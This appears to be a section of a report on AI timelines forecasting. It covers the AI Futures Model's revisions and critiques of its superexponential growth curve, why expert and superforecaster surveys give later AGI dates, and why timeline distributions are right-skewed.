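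In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) changed two of these inputs. After METR published new measurements, Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon required for AC, at 80% success, from three years to one. The first change follows fairly directly from data, but Kokotajlo made the second because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and someone equally impressed could have left the requirement unchanged.

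After AC, the most important parameter is how fast AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. On the model's scale, the August medians were 2.3 for Lifland, 2.69 for Halstead and 3 for Kokotajlo. Lifland had raised the figure from 2.1 because of early results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation that tests AI's research taste. Its tests use tasks with checkable answers, so they may not capture the slower judgements that a research programme depends on.

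### The August revisions

The revised model uses time horizons, coding uplift and revenue to set the level of effective compute at which AI becomes an Automated Coder (AC). For horizons and revenue, the modellers choose a target, extend the trend to it and read off the effective compute. For uplift, they enter today's value and its current rate of growth. These fix the curve for coding automation, which gives the level required for AC.

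Each forecaster assigns weights to the three methods, and the model uses them to mix the methods' distributions. Suppose the chance of AC by the end of 2028 is 50% using uplift, 30% using horizons and 60% using revenue, and the weights are 60%, 20% and 20%. The mixture gives a chance of 0.6 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 48%. Mixing keeps the extreme dates from every method, whereas averaging the three dates in each run would pull them towards the middle. Uplift gets the most weight, partly because its growth should stay closer to exponential as effective compute rises.

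Lifland and colleagues also added the leading company's training runs to the model. In the earlier version, every improvement in software immediately made the AIs doing the research more capable. In reality, a better training method doesn't help until the company has trained an AI with it. Suppose an AI takes three months to train. If methods become twice as efficient every year, the latest methods will be about 19% more efficient than the ones used to train it by the time it is finished. If they become twice as efficient every month, they will be eight times as efficient. The delay therefore matters most in simulations with the fastest takeoffs, and including it made those takeoffs less likely.

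A smaller correction fixed double counting. The modellers had treated today's pace of progress as the pace people would achieve without AI, although AI was already helping. They used that pace to work out how much effective compute each gain in capability requires, then applied the result to a future in which AI speeds up research. This counted some of the speed-up twice and made the predicted date for AC too early.

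### From a model's output to a forecast

Each forecaster adjusts the simulation's output for what the model leaves out, and the result is an all-things-considered forecast.

Lifland usually forecasts a later date for AC than the model produces. In December 2025, the model gave Lifland a median in late 2030 and a 90th percentile in 2062, which Lifland moved to mid-2032 and 2085. One reason was that the model might contain unnoticed errors. Lifland had made the same kind of adjustment to the group's previous model, from December 2028 to 2030, and later thought the adjusted date looked better. The other reason was that the modellers assume training data improves in step with algorithms, but companies could run short of good data, especially where AI-generated data is a poor substitute. In August, Lifland again moved the forecast later, but by less, because the group had tested the new model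 more thoroughly.

Halstead thought the August output was too confident, and cut the model's chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The second cut roughly doubles the chance that AC won't arrive by January 2035, from a little over 10% to 20%. Halstead was worried about unknown errors, and also that AI's technical skill might improve faster than its judgement and reliability, so that companies couldn't hand over all their coding even to a very able model. However, spending on data centres looked likely to exceed the model's forecasts, and P-Zero's early results suggested that AI was closer to human research taste than the group had thought, both of which favoured earlier dates.

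For takeoff, Halstead changed the simulated runs themselves. The model leaves out AI speeding up chip design and manufacture, an effect that should make very long takeoffs less likely. Davidson and Houlden (2025) point out in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that Davidson's 2023 model did include hardware research. To make up for the omission, Halstead gave each run a maximum time from AC to TED-AI, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years or no limit. In a quarter of the runs, Halstead also set a minimum of six months, in case real research has delays that the equations miss.

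Kokotajlo's adjustments have been smaller. In December, he kept the model's median but made both very early and very late dates more likely, with a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. In August, he moved the model's AC forecast one month earlier and narrowed it slightly because the three anchoring methods agreed.

These adjustments are reasonable, but they mean that the published forecast comes only partly from the model. Lifland's judgement alone moved the December 90th percentile by 23 years. The late part of that distribution therefore depends heavily on Lifland's general caution about models, and readers who don't share that caution would need a different number.

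### Did the AI 2027 model assume its conclusion?

The most detailed criticism of the group's methods concerns the timelines model it published with *AI 2027*. That model's milestone was a superhuman coder, similar to AC but somewhat harder to reach. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the code and the write-up in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

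The main objection concerned one growth curve. The modellers gave about 40% of the probability to a superexponential trend in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling took 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The total time for infinitely many such doublings is finite:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

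After 45 months, the horizon is infinite. The calculation uses neither the starting horizon nor the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. The table shows how little the starting horizon matters for a target of ten working years, without any speed-up from AI research.

| Starting horizon | Wait with constant doubling time | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
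| 15 nanoseconds | 235 months | 45 months |

An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would start 60 billion times further from the target than one that could manage 15-minute tasks, but on the superexponential curve it would arrive only eight months later. The modellers also fixed the 10% and the 15-minute starting horizon, so the simulation treated both as certain.

When a Reddit user ran the full simulation with a start of 15 nanoseconds, superhuman coders were still most likely to arrive in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, from original medians in 2027 and 2028. The result supports titotal's criticism of the near end of the distribution, where the superexponential runs are concentrated. The later median also shows that the starting value did affect the other runs.

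Even the runs labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially, because the model added a speed-up from AI-assisted research. titotal ran that part of the model backwards and found that it implied progress was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI was making algorithmic progress only 3-30% faster.

The historical data were not enough to determine which curve was right. METR's trend had 11 points at the time, and titotal fitted two different superexponential curves to them almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible rationale, put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never. The group's preferred alternative model had the same problem. It was supposed to start from AI's scores on RE-Bench,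 a set of machine-learning research tasks, but the simulation never used the curve fitted to those scores and instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model's typical output, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and promised to explain that the RE-Bench dates relied partly on judgement. But they still defended superexponential growth, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one day to ten, so doublings should eventually become easier. They also thought that leaving out an important effect because nobody had measured it would make a forecast worse, and called theirs the "least bad" model available. They calculated that someone who rejected superexponential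 growth but accepted the rest of the model would still see a more than 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

Other readers mostly accepted the technical findings but disagreed about how much they mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to different views of how closely a model must match past data, and finds titotal too strict in places. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts the flaws but argues that a flawed model can still be useful.

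On the curve itself, titotal has the stronger argument. The early dates depended on each doubling being 10% easier than the last, starting now. Doublings may well get easier eventually, but that does not imply this rate or starting point.

### What the rebuilt model changed

With Lifland's median inputs, the horizon version of the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, while the December 2025 model put it in December 2031. The group broke down this difference of about five years.

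| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Including experiment compute as a limit | 1 year |

Most of the delay came from better modelling, and only a small part from new evidence about AI. In the old model, the modellers had unknowingly assumed that software improvements would not get harder to find, so that doubling the speed of research would double the rate of progress indefinitely. A bug in how the model estimated the speed-up from partly automated research added to the error.

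Lifland's and Kokotajlo's median settings kept the superexponential curve. In August the group made uplift its main anchor, and because uplift doesn't need to become infinite for AI to reach AC, the forecast depends much less on the curve's exact shape. The model still guarantees that AI will reach AC given enough effective compute, because it sets the ceiling on coding automation at 105%. This assumption is milder because it doesn't set a date, but like the curve, it comes from an argument about what AI must eventually be able to do, not from measurement.

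### What does a simulation add to guesswork?

The group acknowledges that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". One commenter on titotal's critique concluded that a forecaster who picks a sensitive function and then parameters that feel right might as well draw the graph by hand. Another commenter thought the model made more sense as a check that the group's view of the future did not conflict with known trends.

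But the modellers found the error about diminishing returns because they had to write down an equation for how research becomes progress, and a drawing would not have exposed it. Correcting the equation changed their minds. In December, Kokotajlo felt that AC could not be more than five years away, but mostly deferred to the model and moved to later dates. Writing the guesses down also shows which ones deserve more work, and learning that the growth of research taste matters is much more useful than arguing about a median.

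Kwa's simpler model tests whether the complicated structure is necessary. It has eight parameters and leaves out time horizons and research taste. In the model, AI automates a growing share of AI research but never all of it, and people remain the bottleneck on the rest. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other 10%, and research labour becomes ten times as productive. More compute and more efficient software increase the share that AI can do, which makes software improve faster.

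With these deliberately cautious assumptions, AI automates 99% of AI research in late 2032 in the median run. This date depends most on β and on how much more capability it takes to automate the next group of tasks. Kwa concluded that superhuman AI researchers should arrive before 2036 unless progress stalls or people choose to slow it.

This shows that the expectation of very extensive automation by the 2030s doesn't depend on the AI Futures Model's more speculative parts. But it doesn't independently confirm that expectation, because Kwa took the parameter ranges from other timelines models and from asking around. METR also explains that such a model is hard to test against the past, because it mainly describes the effect of automating AI research, and hardly any of that research was automated before 2025.

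The AI Futures Model did badly on its first serious test, in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the model had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of less than 4% with Kokotajlo's inputs, and an even lower one with Lifland's and Halstead's. The group took the result as evidence that the model was wrong, although a good model should occasionally give such a low probability to something that happens.

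The group then discarded every simulation run that did not match the 1.7x speed-up. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the median date was later, because the runs that met both conditions improved less steeply. A simple extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027.

Filtering is a quick way to update a forecast, since the remaining runs contain combinations of inputs that fit the new evidence. It works only if the model's equations are right and the inputs were wrong. Few runs remain when the observation is this unlikely, and they come from the edges of the ranges that the forecasters originally chose. The group considered changing both the equations and the inputs, but could not determine which had caused the error. Filtering also ignores the uncertainty in the 1.7x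 figure. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's speed-up from all causes had been as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x.

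## Why do surveyed experts give later dates?

The forecasters in the previous sections spend much of their time on AI timelines and read one another's work. Larger and more varied groups expect similar milestones much later, sometimes decades later.

The most recent comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting world events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

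For this question, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It had to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Panellists first gave a probability that it would, with a median of 80% in both groups, and then a year for its arrival if it did. Combining the experts' two answers gives a rough overall forecast.

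| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Quoting 2050 as the experts' median makes their forecasts sound earlier than they are, because the overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. The experts are also far from unanimous. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts on an earlier set of questions to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

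### Is the panel forecasting something harder?

The panel's AGI requires less skill than TED-AI, which has to match top human experts and not just the 90th percentile. Yet Greenblatt's forecasts from the same spring imply a median of about 2034 for TED-AI, which is earlier than the panel's date for AGI. METR's November report on Anthropic can't explain this gap either, because it came after both forecasts, although it may have widened the gap since.

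Some details of the question push the panel's date back. AGI counts as having arrived only when more than half the panellists agree that it has, and people may disagree about that for years. Ball and Cotra, for example, disagreed over Claude Opus 4.5. A company might also keep such a system for its own research instead of selling it. And unlike the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the published question doesn't include the assumption that nobody slows AI down. Together these details could easily account for several years of the sixteen-year gap, but probably not all of it.

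Questions that ask panellists to predict one another's future answers are also easy to misread. The Institute once reported these predictions as if they were probabilities of the events themselves. titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, described the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the Institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

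### How wording moves the answer

The strongest evidence that wording matters comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The two milestones sound nearly the same, but the median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Both questions were about feasibility, regardless of adoption.

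An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap is therefore hard to defend as a considered forecast. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years, so it isn't a fluke.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. The occupation question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

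A second experiment in the same survey changed only how respondents gave their answers. Half gave the year by which they thought the task milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, which implied a wait of 34 years. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave the two equal weight to reach the published date of 2047.

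Grace and colleagues calculated these medians by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding where the average passed 50%. The result also isn't the date a typical respondent gave, and very late forecasts can have a large effect on it. If 45% of respondents thought a milestone would never come, the rest would have to be more than 90% sure that it had arrived before the average reached 50%.

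People can choose whichever of the two headline numbers they prefer. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that the task figure had been reported far more widely than the occupation figure, and combined the two questions into a single estimate. But a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, arguing against short timelines, quoted the occupation figure, 2116, as the experts' view.

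Forecasting platforms have the same problem. The median forecast on Metaculus in October 2022 was 2028 for a "weak" version of AGI and 2040 for a "strong" one, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

But wording can't explain why people give earlier dates when researchers repeat a question. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI academics, the median date moved 13 years earlier for the question about tasks and 48 years earlier for the one about occupations. Superforecasters' forecasts have moved earlier too. In a 2022 tournament, they gave AGI about a 21% chance by 2050. The 2026 panel's answers imply about 40% by 2047, although the definition of AGI and some of the forecasters had changed.

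### How well have the panels done so far?

The Institute also asked its panel to forecast METR's time horizons, because those forecasts can be scored much sooner than one for 2050. When the spring survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5.

Both figures imply a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original estimate from 2025. By April, Kokotajlo was using four months, which would have given a horizon of about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the growth the panel expected over eight months had come in less than three weeks. The panel was partly unlucky, since that model was ahead of the long-run trend.

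The experts' longer forecast is even harder to reconcile with the trend. They expected an 8-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, but even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, as in the old trend, it would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. Reaching it in 2030 would mean that doublings took at least 18 months on average. The superforecasters' median was 2028, much closer to the old trend. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, but the panel may also not have calculated what the trend implied.

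The panel had underestimated AI progress before. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI outpaced most panellists' near-term expectations. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

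Lack of time is a plausible reason. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel every month, on subjects ranging from robotics to geopolitics, so panellists may not have long for any one question. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, by contrast, return to the same question several times a year. Superforecasters are skilled at weighing evidence, but that skill is less useful if they don't have time to look up the latest doubling time.

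People who follow AI closely can still expect a late date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined an open survey of predictions about AI's progress during 2025. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Such forecasts don't settle the matter, because people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about how much AI with those scores will change the world. Epoch AI's example is the disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades.

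The panels' misses should reduce confidence in their near-term forecasts more than in their date for AGI, because the misses all concerned mathematics or programming, where answers are relatively easy to check. The AGI question covers every office job, including the parts that have no such easy check.

### Do insiders know something?

Perhaps people inside AI companies expect faster progress because they see evidence that others don't. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic's own staff mostly the same questions in August. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. According to Park's Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the company polled 1,334 employees from every department and 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel.

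The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how much better it would get. Most of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work. Only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs.

A Nobel-level discovery isn't the same as AGI, since an AI could make one and still be unable to run an office well. The surveys also differed in that adults could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip a question. Sacher and colleagues left out the 12-21% of adults who answered "don't know" on each question. Counting them as not expecting the discovery would lower the 39% to 31-34%. Opinion may also be changing, since a repeat of the public survey in September gave 44%.

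Sacher and colleagues suggest that the two groups have had different experiences of AI. Among adults who use it at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Somebody who has watched AI take over much of a job within a year will naturally expect similar changes to follow.

But that experience may not be typical. Many of Anthropic's staff write code, which AI does unusually well. They may also have joined the company because they already expected rapid progress, and they have a stake in its success. The commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that company leaders' dates are weak evidence because their incentives are so strong. The survey can't separate any of these effects from the effect of inside information.

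Internal evidence can also look stronger than it is. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, discusses an Anthropic test of whether Claude Mythos could suggest better research directions than the company's staff had chosen. It did so 64% of the time when the staff already thought they had gone wrong, but only 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. Other AIs judged the results.

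Forecasters can reach early dates without inside information. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt all work outside the AI companies and rely heavily on published evidence.

### Who chooses to forecast AI?

People who think superintelligence is close have a reason to spend their careers forecasting it. Those who think it is fifty years away mostly work on something else, so specialists would tend to have short timelines even if the evidence favoured neither side. Survey dates can also be early when participants select themselves. In the open survey on 2025, the median participant expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

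Agreement among specialists is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who disagreed were less likely to become specialists. This selection doesn't show that the specialists are wrong. Most epidemiologists presumably think epidemics are important, and people don't ignore their forecasts for that reason.

The best argument for the panel's later dates is that well-informed people still can't settle the main questions. Wiblin thought in July that full automation of AI research was plausible in 2028, but also saw a very real chance of a takeoff lasting until the mid-2030s. The open questions included whether training on checkable tasks also improves AI at messier work, and how much a shortage of computing power would slow automated research. Wiblin says disagreement over such questions divides people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who think it is 15 to 25 years away. A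 panellist who is unsure of the answers might reasonably spread their probability across that range, and allow extra time because big projects usually run late.

The specialists' best reply is that general caution has led the panels to underestimate AI on the questions scored so far. That is a good reason to give the panels little weight on what will happen by 2028, but a much weaker reason to dismiss their dates in the 2040s, because an AI can beat every forecast about programming and still be unable to do many other jobs.

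Better surveys could separate some of these explanations. In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute gave eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters the same hypothetical scenarios of AI progress and asked what would follow. If two groups still disagree when they start from the same scenario, their dispute isn't only about how fast AI is improving. With 18 people, the pilot was too small to reveal much about either group. Anthropic could test for selection more directly by surveying employees in their first week and again a year later. If new recruits already expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, they didn't form that view by using the company's unreleased models.

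## Why do the distributions rise early and trail off slowly?

People who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive still tend to draw distributions of the same shape. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the philosopher Toby Ord points out in his essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) that all three curves have the same shape, stretched by different amounts. Each climbs quickly to a peak and then falls away over decades. Statisticians call such a distribution right-skewed, because its long tail is on the right.

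The distributions have this shape partly because a milestone can't arrive before today but can be arbitrarily late. If a forecaster's median is three years away, the milestone can come at most three years early, but it could come a century late. According to a reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Broad Timelines*, the 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence were 2027 and 2195 in Kokotajlo's forecast at the time, and 2028 and 2165 in Lifland's.

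### Adding up delays

Superintelligence probably requires several steps, and any of them could take far longer than expected. Suppose only two steps remain, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years, regardless of how long the other takes. The table gives the total time in years for the nine equally likely combinations.

| | Second step takes 1 | Second step takes 2 | Second step takes 6 |
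|---|---|---|---|
| First step takes 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| First step takes 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| First step takes 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 |

The median time to finish both steps is seven years, although the medians for the individual steps add up to only four. In order, the nine possible totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years. Both steps are finished within four years only if neither has the six-year delay, which happens in four of the nine cases.

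If each step ends in a milestone, the median for the first milestone is two years from now and the median for the second is seven years from now. The medians are five years apart, even though the typical delay between the milestones is only two years.

This is largely why the gap between Greenblatt's medians for AI R&D parity and TED-AI, in the Redwood Research forecasts, is twice the typical delay between the two milestones. Some of the difference arises because Greenblatt estimated that delay only for futures in which parity comes before 2035. This leaves out the slowest futures, and Greenblatt expects takeoff to be faster when parity comes early.

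Such correlations can change both the median and the chance of a long wait. If the second step in the example always took exactly as long as the first, the total could only be 2, 4 or 12 years. The median would fall from seven years to four, and the gap between the milestones' medians would be two years, the same as the typical delay. But the chance of waiting 12 years would rise from one in nine to one in three. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that early arrival and fast takeoff go together. In notes on the December 2025 model, published by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo suggested that takeoff might be extremely fast if it came late, because companies would have built up so much compute.

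Greenblatt presents the effect as a general rule for right-skewed delays, but it is only a tendency. If each of two independent steps took one year with 80% probability and ten years otherwise, both would take one year 64% of the time. The median total would then be two years, the same as the sum of the medians.

A forecast can also move earlier when events go exactly as expected. In the original example, someone who learned that the first step would take two years, its median, would cut the median total from seven years to four, because this rules out the six-year delay that was making the forecast late. Greenblatt says that learning superexponential growth had started at the median expected time would still have led to a shorter timeline, because much of the timeline's length came from the chance that one factor or another would be very slow.

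### How growth can reach infinity

The steep rise at the near end comes partly from AI speeding up AI research, and partly from superexponential growth. If each doubling of the time horizon takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, as in the *AI 2027* model, the horizon becomes infinite after a finite time. With a first doubling of 4 months, a 10% reduction gives 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, and a 5% reduction gives 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80 months. Dividing by the percentage also skews the forecast. Suppose a forecaster guesses 10% but thinks 5% and 15% equally plausible. Using 15% would make the horizon infinite 13 months sooner, whereas 5% would delay that by 40 months, and with no reduction it would never happen.

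On such a curve, even large disagreements about the target hardly affect the date. Starting from a horizon of one working week, the 10% curve reaches about 180 working years after 30 months and about 76,000 working years after 36. Two forecasters who chose these horizons as their targets would differ by a factor of about 400 on the target but only six months on the date. If every doubling took four months, their dates would be almost three years apart. In a simulation, the superexponential runs cluster at early dates for this reason, while the other runs spread out over the following decades.

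Kokotajlo's argument for expecting this growth uses a simple picture, which came up in a discussion with readers of the AI Futures Project's model. A person and an AI start the same project. The AI takes an early lead because it is fast and knows a lot, but the person makes steadier progress and eventually catches up. The AI's time horizon is the moment when that happens:

horizon = AI's early lead ÷ (person's pace − AI's pace)

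Say the AI starts with a lead of 10 units of progress and the person makes 1 unit an hour. If the AI makes half a unit an hour, the person catches up after 20 hours. At 0.75 units it takes 40 hours, and at 0.875 it takes 80. The first doubling required the AI to improve by 0.25 units an hour, but the second required only 0.125. Once the AI makes 1 unit an hour, the person never catches up, however long the project, so the AI's horizon is infinite even though its ability is finite.

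Greenblatt has a more practical explanation. An AI that reliably notices and fixes its own mistakes can keep working on a task almost indefinitely, so beyond some point longer tasks are not much harder for it.

One of the readers, a physicist, objected that any real AI is a finite system and must have a finite horizon. Chess programs overtook people long ago and have kept improving, but their ratings are still finite. The chain reaction in a nuclear bomb grows superexponentially for a moment, then stops after releasing a finite amount of energy. The physicist also thought AI could be superhuman without an infinite horizon. A software engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software has only ten years of practice at it, so an AI that could reliably do ten-year tasks would already surpass any individual.

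Kokotajlo conceded that progress slows and eventually levels off for both people and AIs, but found that redrawing the picture with curved lines gave similar results. Kokotajlo also agreed that the physicist's alternative, an exponential trend with a lower horizon for AC, was reasonable. The two approaches can give similar dates for AC, so forecasters don't have to settle whether the horizon ever becomes infinite.

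The finite limit is an idealisation. On the 10% curve, a doubling would take about 15 days after the first 20 doublings, and about one day after 44. Companies can't train and test new models that quickly. The limit also depends on the reduction staying at 10%. If the first doubling took 4 months, and the second, third and fourth took a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, each would still be shorter than the last, but their total would grow without limit and the horizon would never become infinite. Slower growth in compute could break the pattern much sooner.

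There is little direct evidence that the curve has started. In December 2025, Kokotajlo doubted that the recent acceleration in time horizons was the start of it, because scores on other tests had sped up too, and nobody expects those to follow such a curve. Greenblatt thinks it has begun for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but the estimate Greenblatt gave for the horizon on those tasks ran from a month to several years, which is too wide to show the shape of a curve. METR's main trend had a doubling time of about 3.6 months both in early 2026 and in November, which looks more like a fast exponential.

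### Slower growth in compute and staff

If a milestone hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, each further year will probably bring less progress than a year does now. Available compute has been tripling annually, according to Wiblin, but the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. AI companies have made up some of the difference by buying chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones, computers and games consoles. This can't continue for long, because an industry that already used a quarter of the world's chips could increase its share fourfold at most.

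Wiblin expects AI to take a huge fraction of all chips and memory by 2030, after which progress should slow. In spring 2026, Greenblatt already saw signs of a memory shortage and expected compute growth to start slowing within about three years. The AI Futures Project adds that companies could run short of investment, energy or people to hire.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much this would matter. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that the algorithms which raise effective compute improve through experiments, which need compute themselves. Both the horizon and the compute spent on research and training have grown at steady rates since 2019. Under these assumptions, the two growth rates must be proportional:

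future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, so does the horizon's growth. Including research staff in the calculation makes that fall about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own forecast of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moved the projected date for AI to reach a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay was longer, at seven years, because AI starts further from that target and has to cover more of the distance after the slowdown.

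The same effect stretches the late half of a timeline distribution. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months for the next two years and every twelve months after that.

| Doublings needed | Years if the pace continues | Years with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 |

A forecaster who thought all five targets equally likely would start with a symmetrical distribution from one to five years. The slowdown does not change the early dates but delays the latest one by three years.

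Whitfill and colleagues tested the assumption that the horizon rises steadily with compute by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. The horizon rose with compute in close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with some flattening among the largest models. If that flattening is real, the delays are much longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

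Whitfill and colleagues' dates already look too late. Models can now do some tasks that take a person a working week, and at METR's recent pace the horizon would reach a working month in mid-2027. They also assume that compute is the only real limit on research, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software ever faster without more chips. If automated researchers can get more from each experiment, a compute slowdown will matter less. The calculation is therefore most useful for futures in which automated research disappoints, and those futures make up most of the long tail.

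### Delays that multiply

Several problems could also occur together. Suppose a milestone is three years away if all goes well, but three independent problems each have a 25% chance of doubling the wait: a shortage of chips, a shortage of good training data and some skill that current methods can't teach.

| Problems that occur | Wait | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 42% |
| One | 6 years | 42% |
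| Two | 12 years | 14% |
| All three | 24 years | 2% |

Each problem alone adds at most three years to the original wait, but all three together add 21. Such a long wait becomes much more likely if the problems share a cause. A collapse in investment, for example, would affect chips, energy and hiring at once. If the three problems always came together, the chance of a 24-year wait would be 25% instead of 2%.

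Nobody can test the far end of such a forecast against a trend. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's time-horizon trend began in 2019, so by this rule it should hold until about 2034. The group runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, but acknowledges that they become less trustworthy the further out they go.

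### Why a slow year can add uncertainty

Replying to a reader, the AI Futures Project agreed that its uncertainty should shrink on average as time passes, but said that it "could easily go up" in a particular year. This could happen if progress were slower than expected, because the early dates would become less likely and more of the probability would lie in the long tail, which spans many more years. More of the remaining work would also take place when compute and staff were growing more slowly.

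We can calculate the first effect using the invented forecast from earlier, which had a 12% chance of arrival in 2027 and a 20% chance in 2028. If both years pass without the milestone, 68% of the original probability is left. Dividing each later probability by 0.68 brings the total back to 100%.

| | Forecast at the start of 2027 | Forecast at the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | August 2028 | early 2030 |
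| Median | spring 2030 | mid-2033 |
| 75th percentile | end of 2035 | late 2042 |

The middle half of the distribution used to cover a little over seven years and now covers more than 12. The median wait has also grown, from 3.3 years to 4.5, even though two years have passed. When a milestone doesn't arrive, a forecaster with a right-skewed distribution can be right to keep lengthening the median wait, though this may look evasive.

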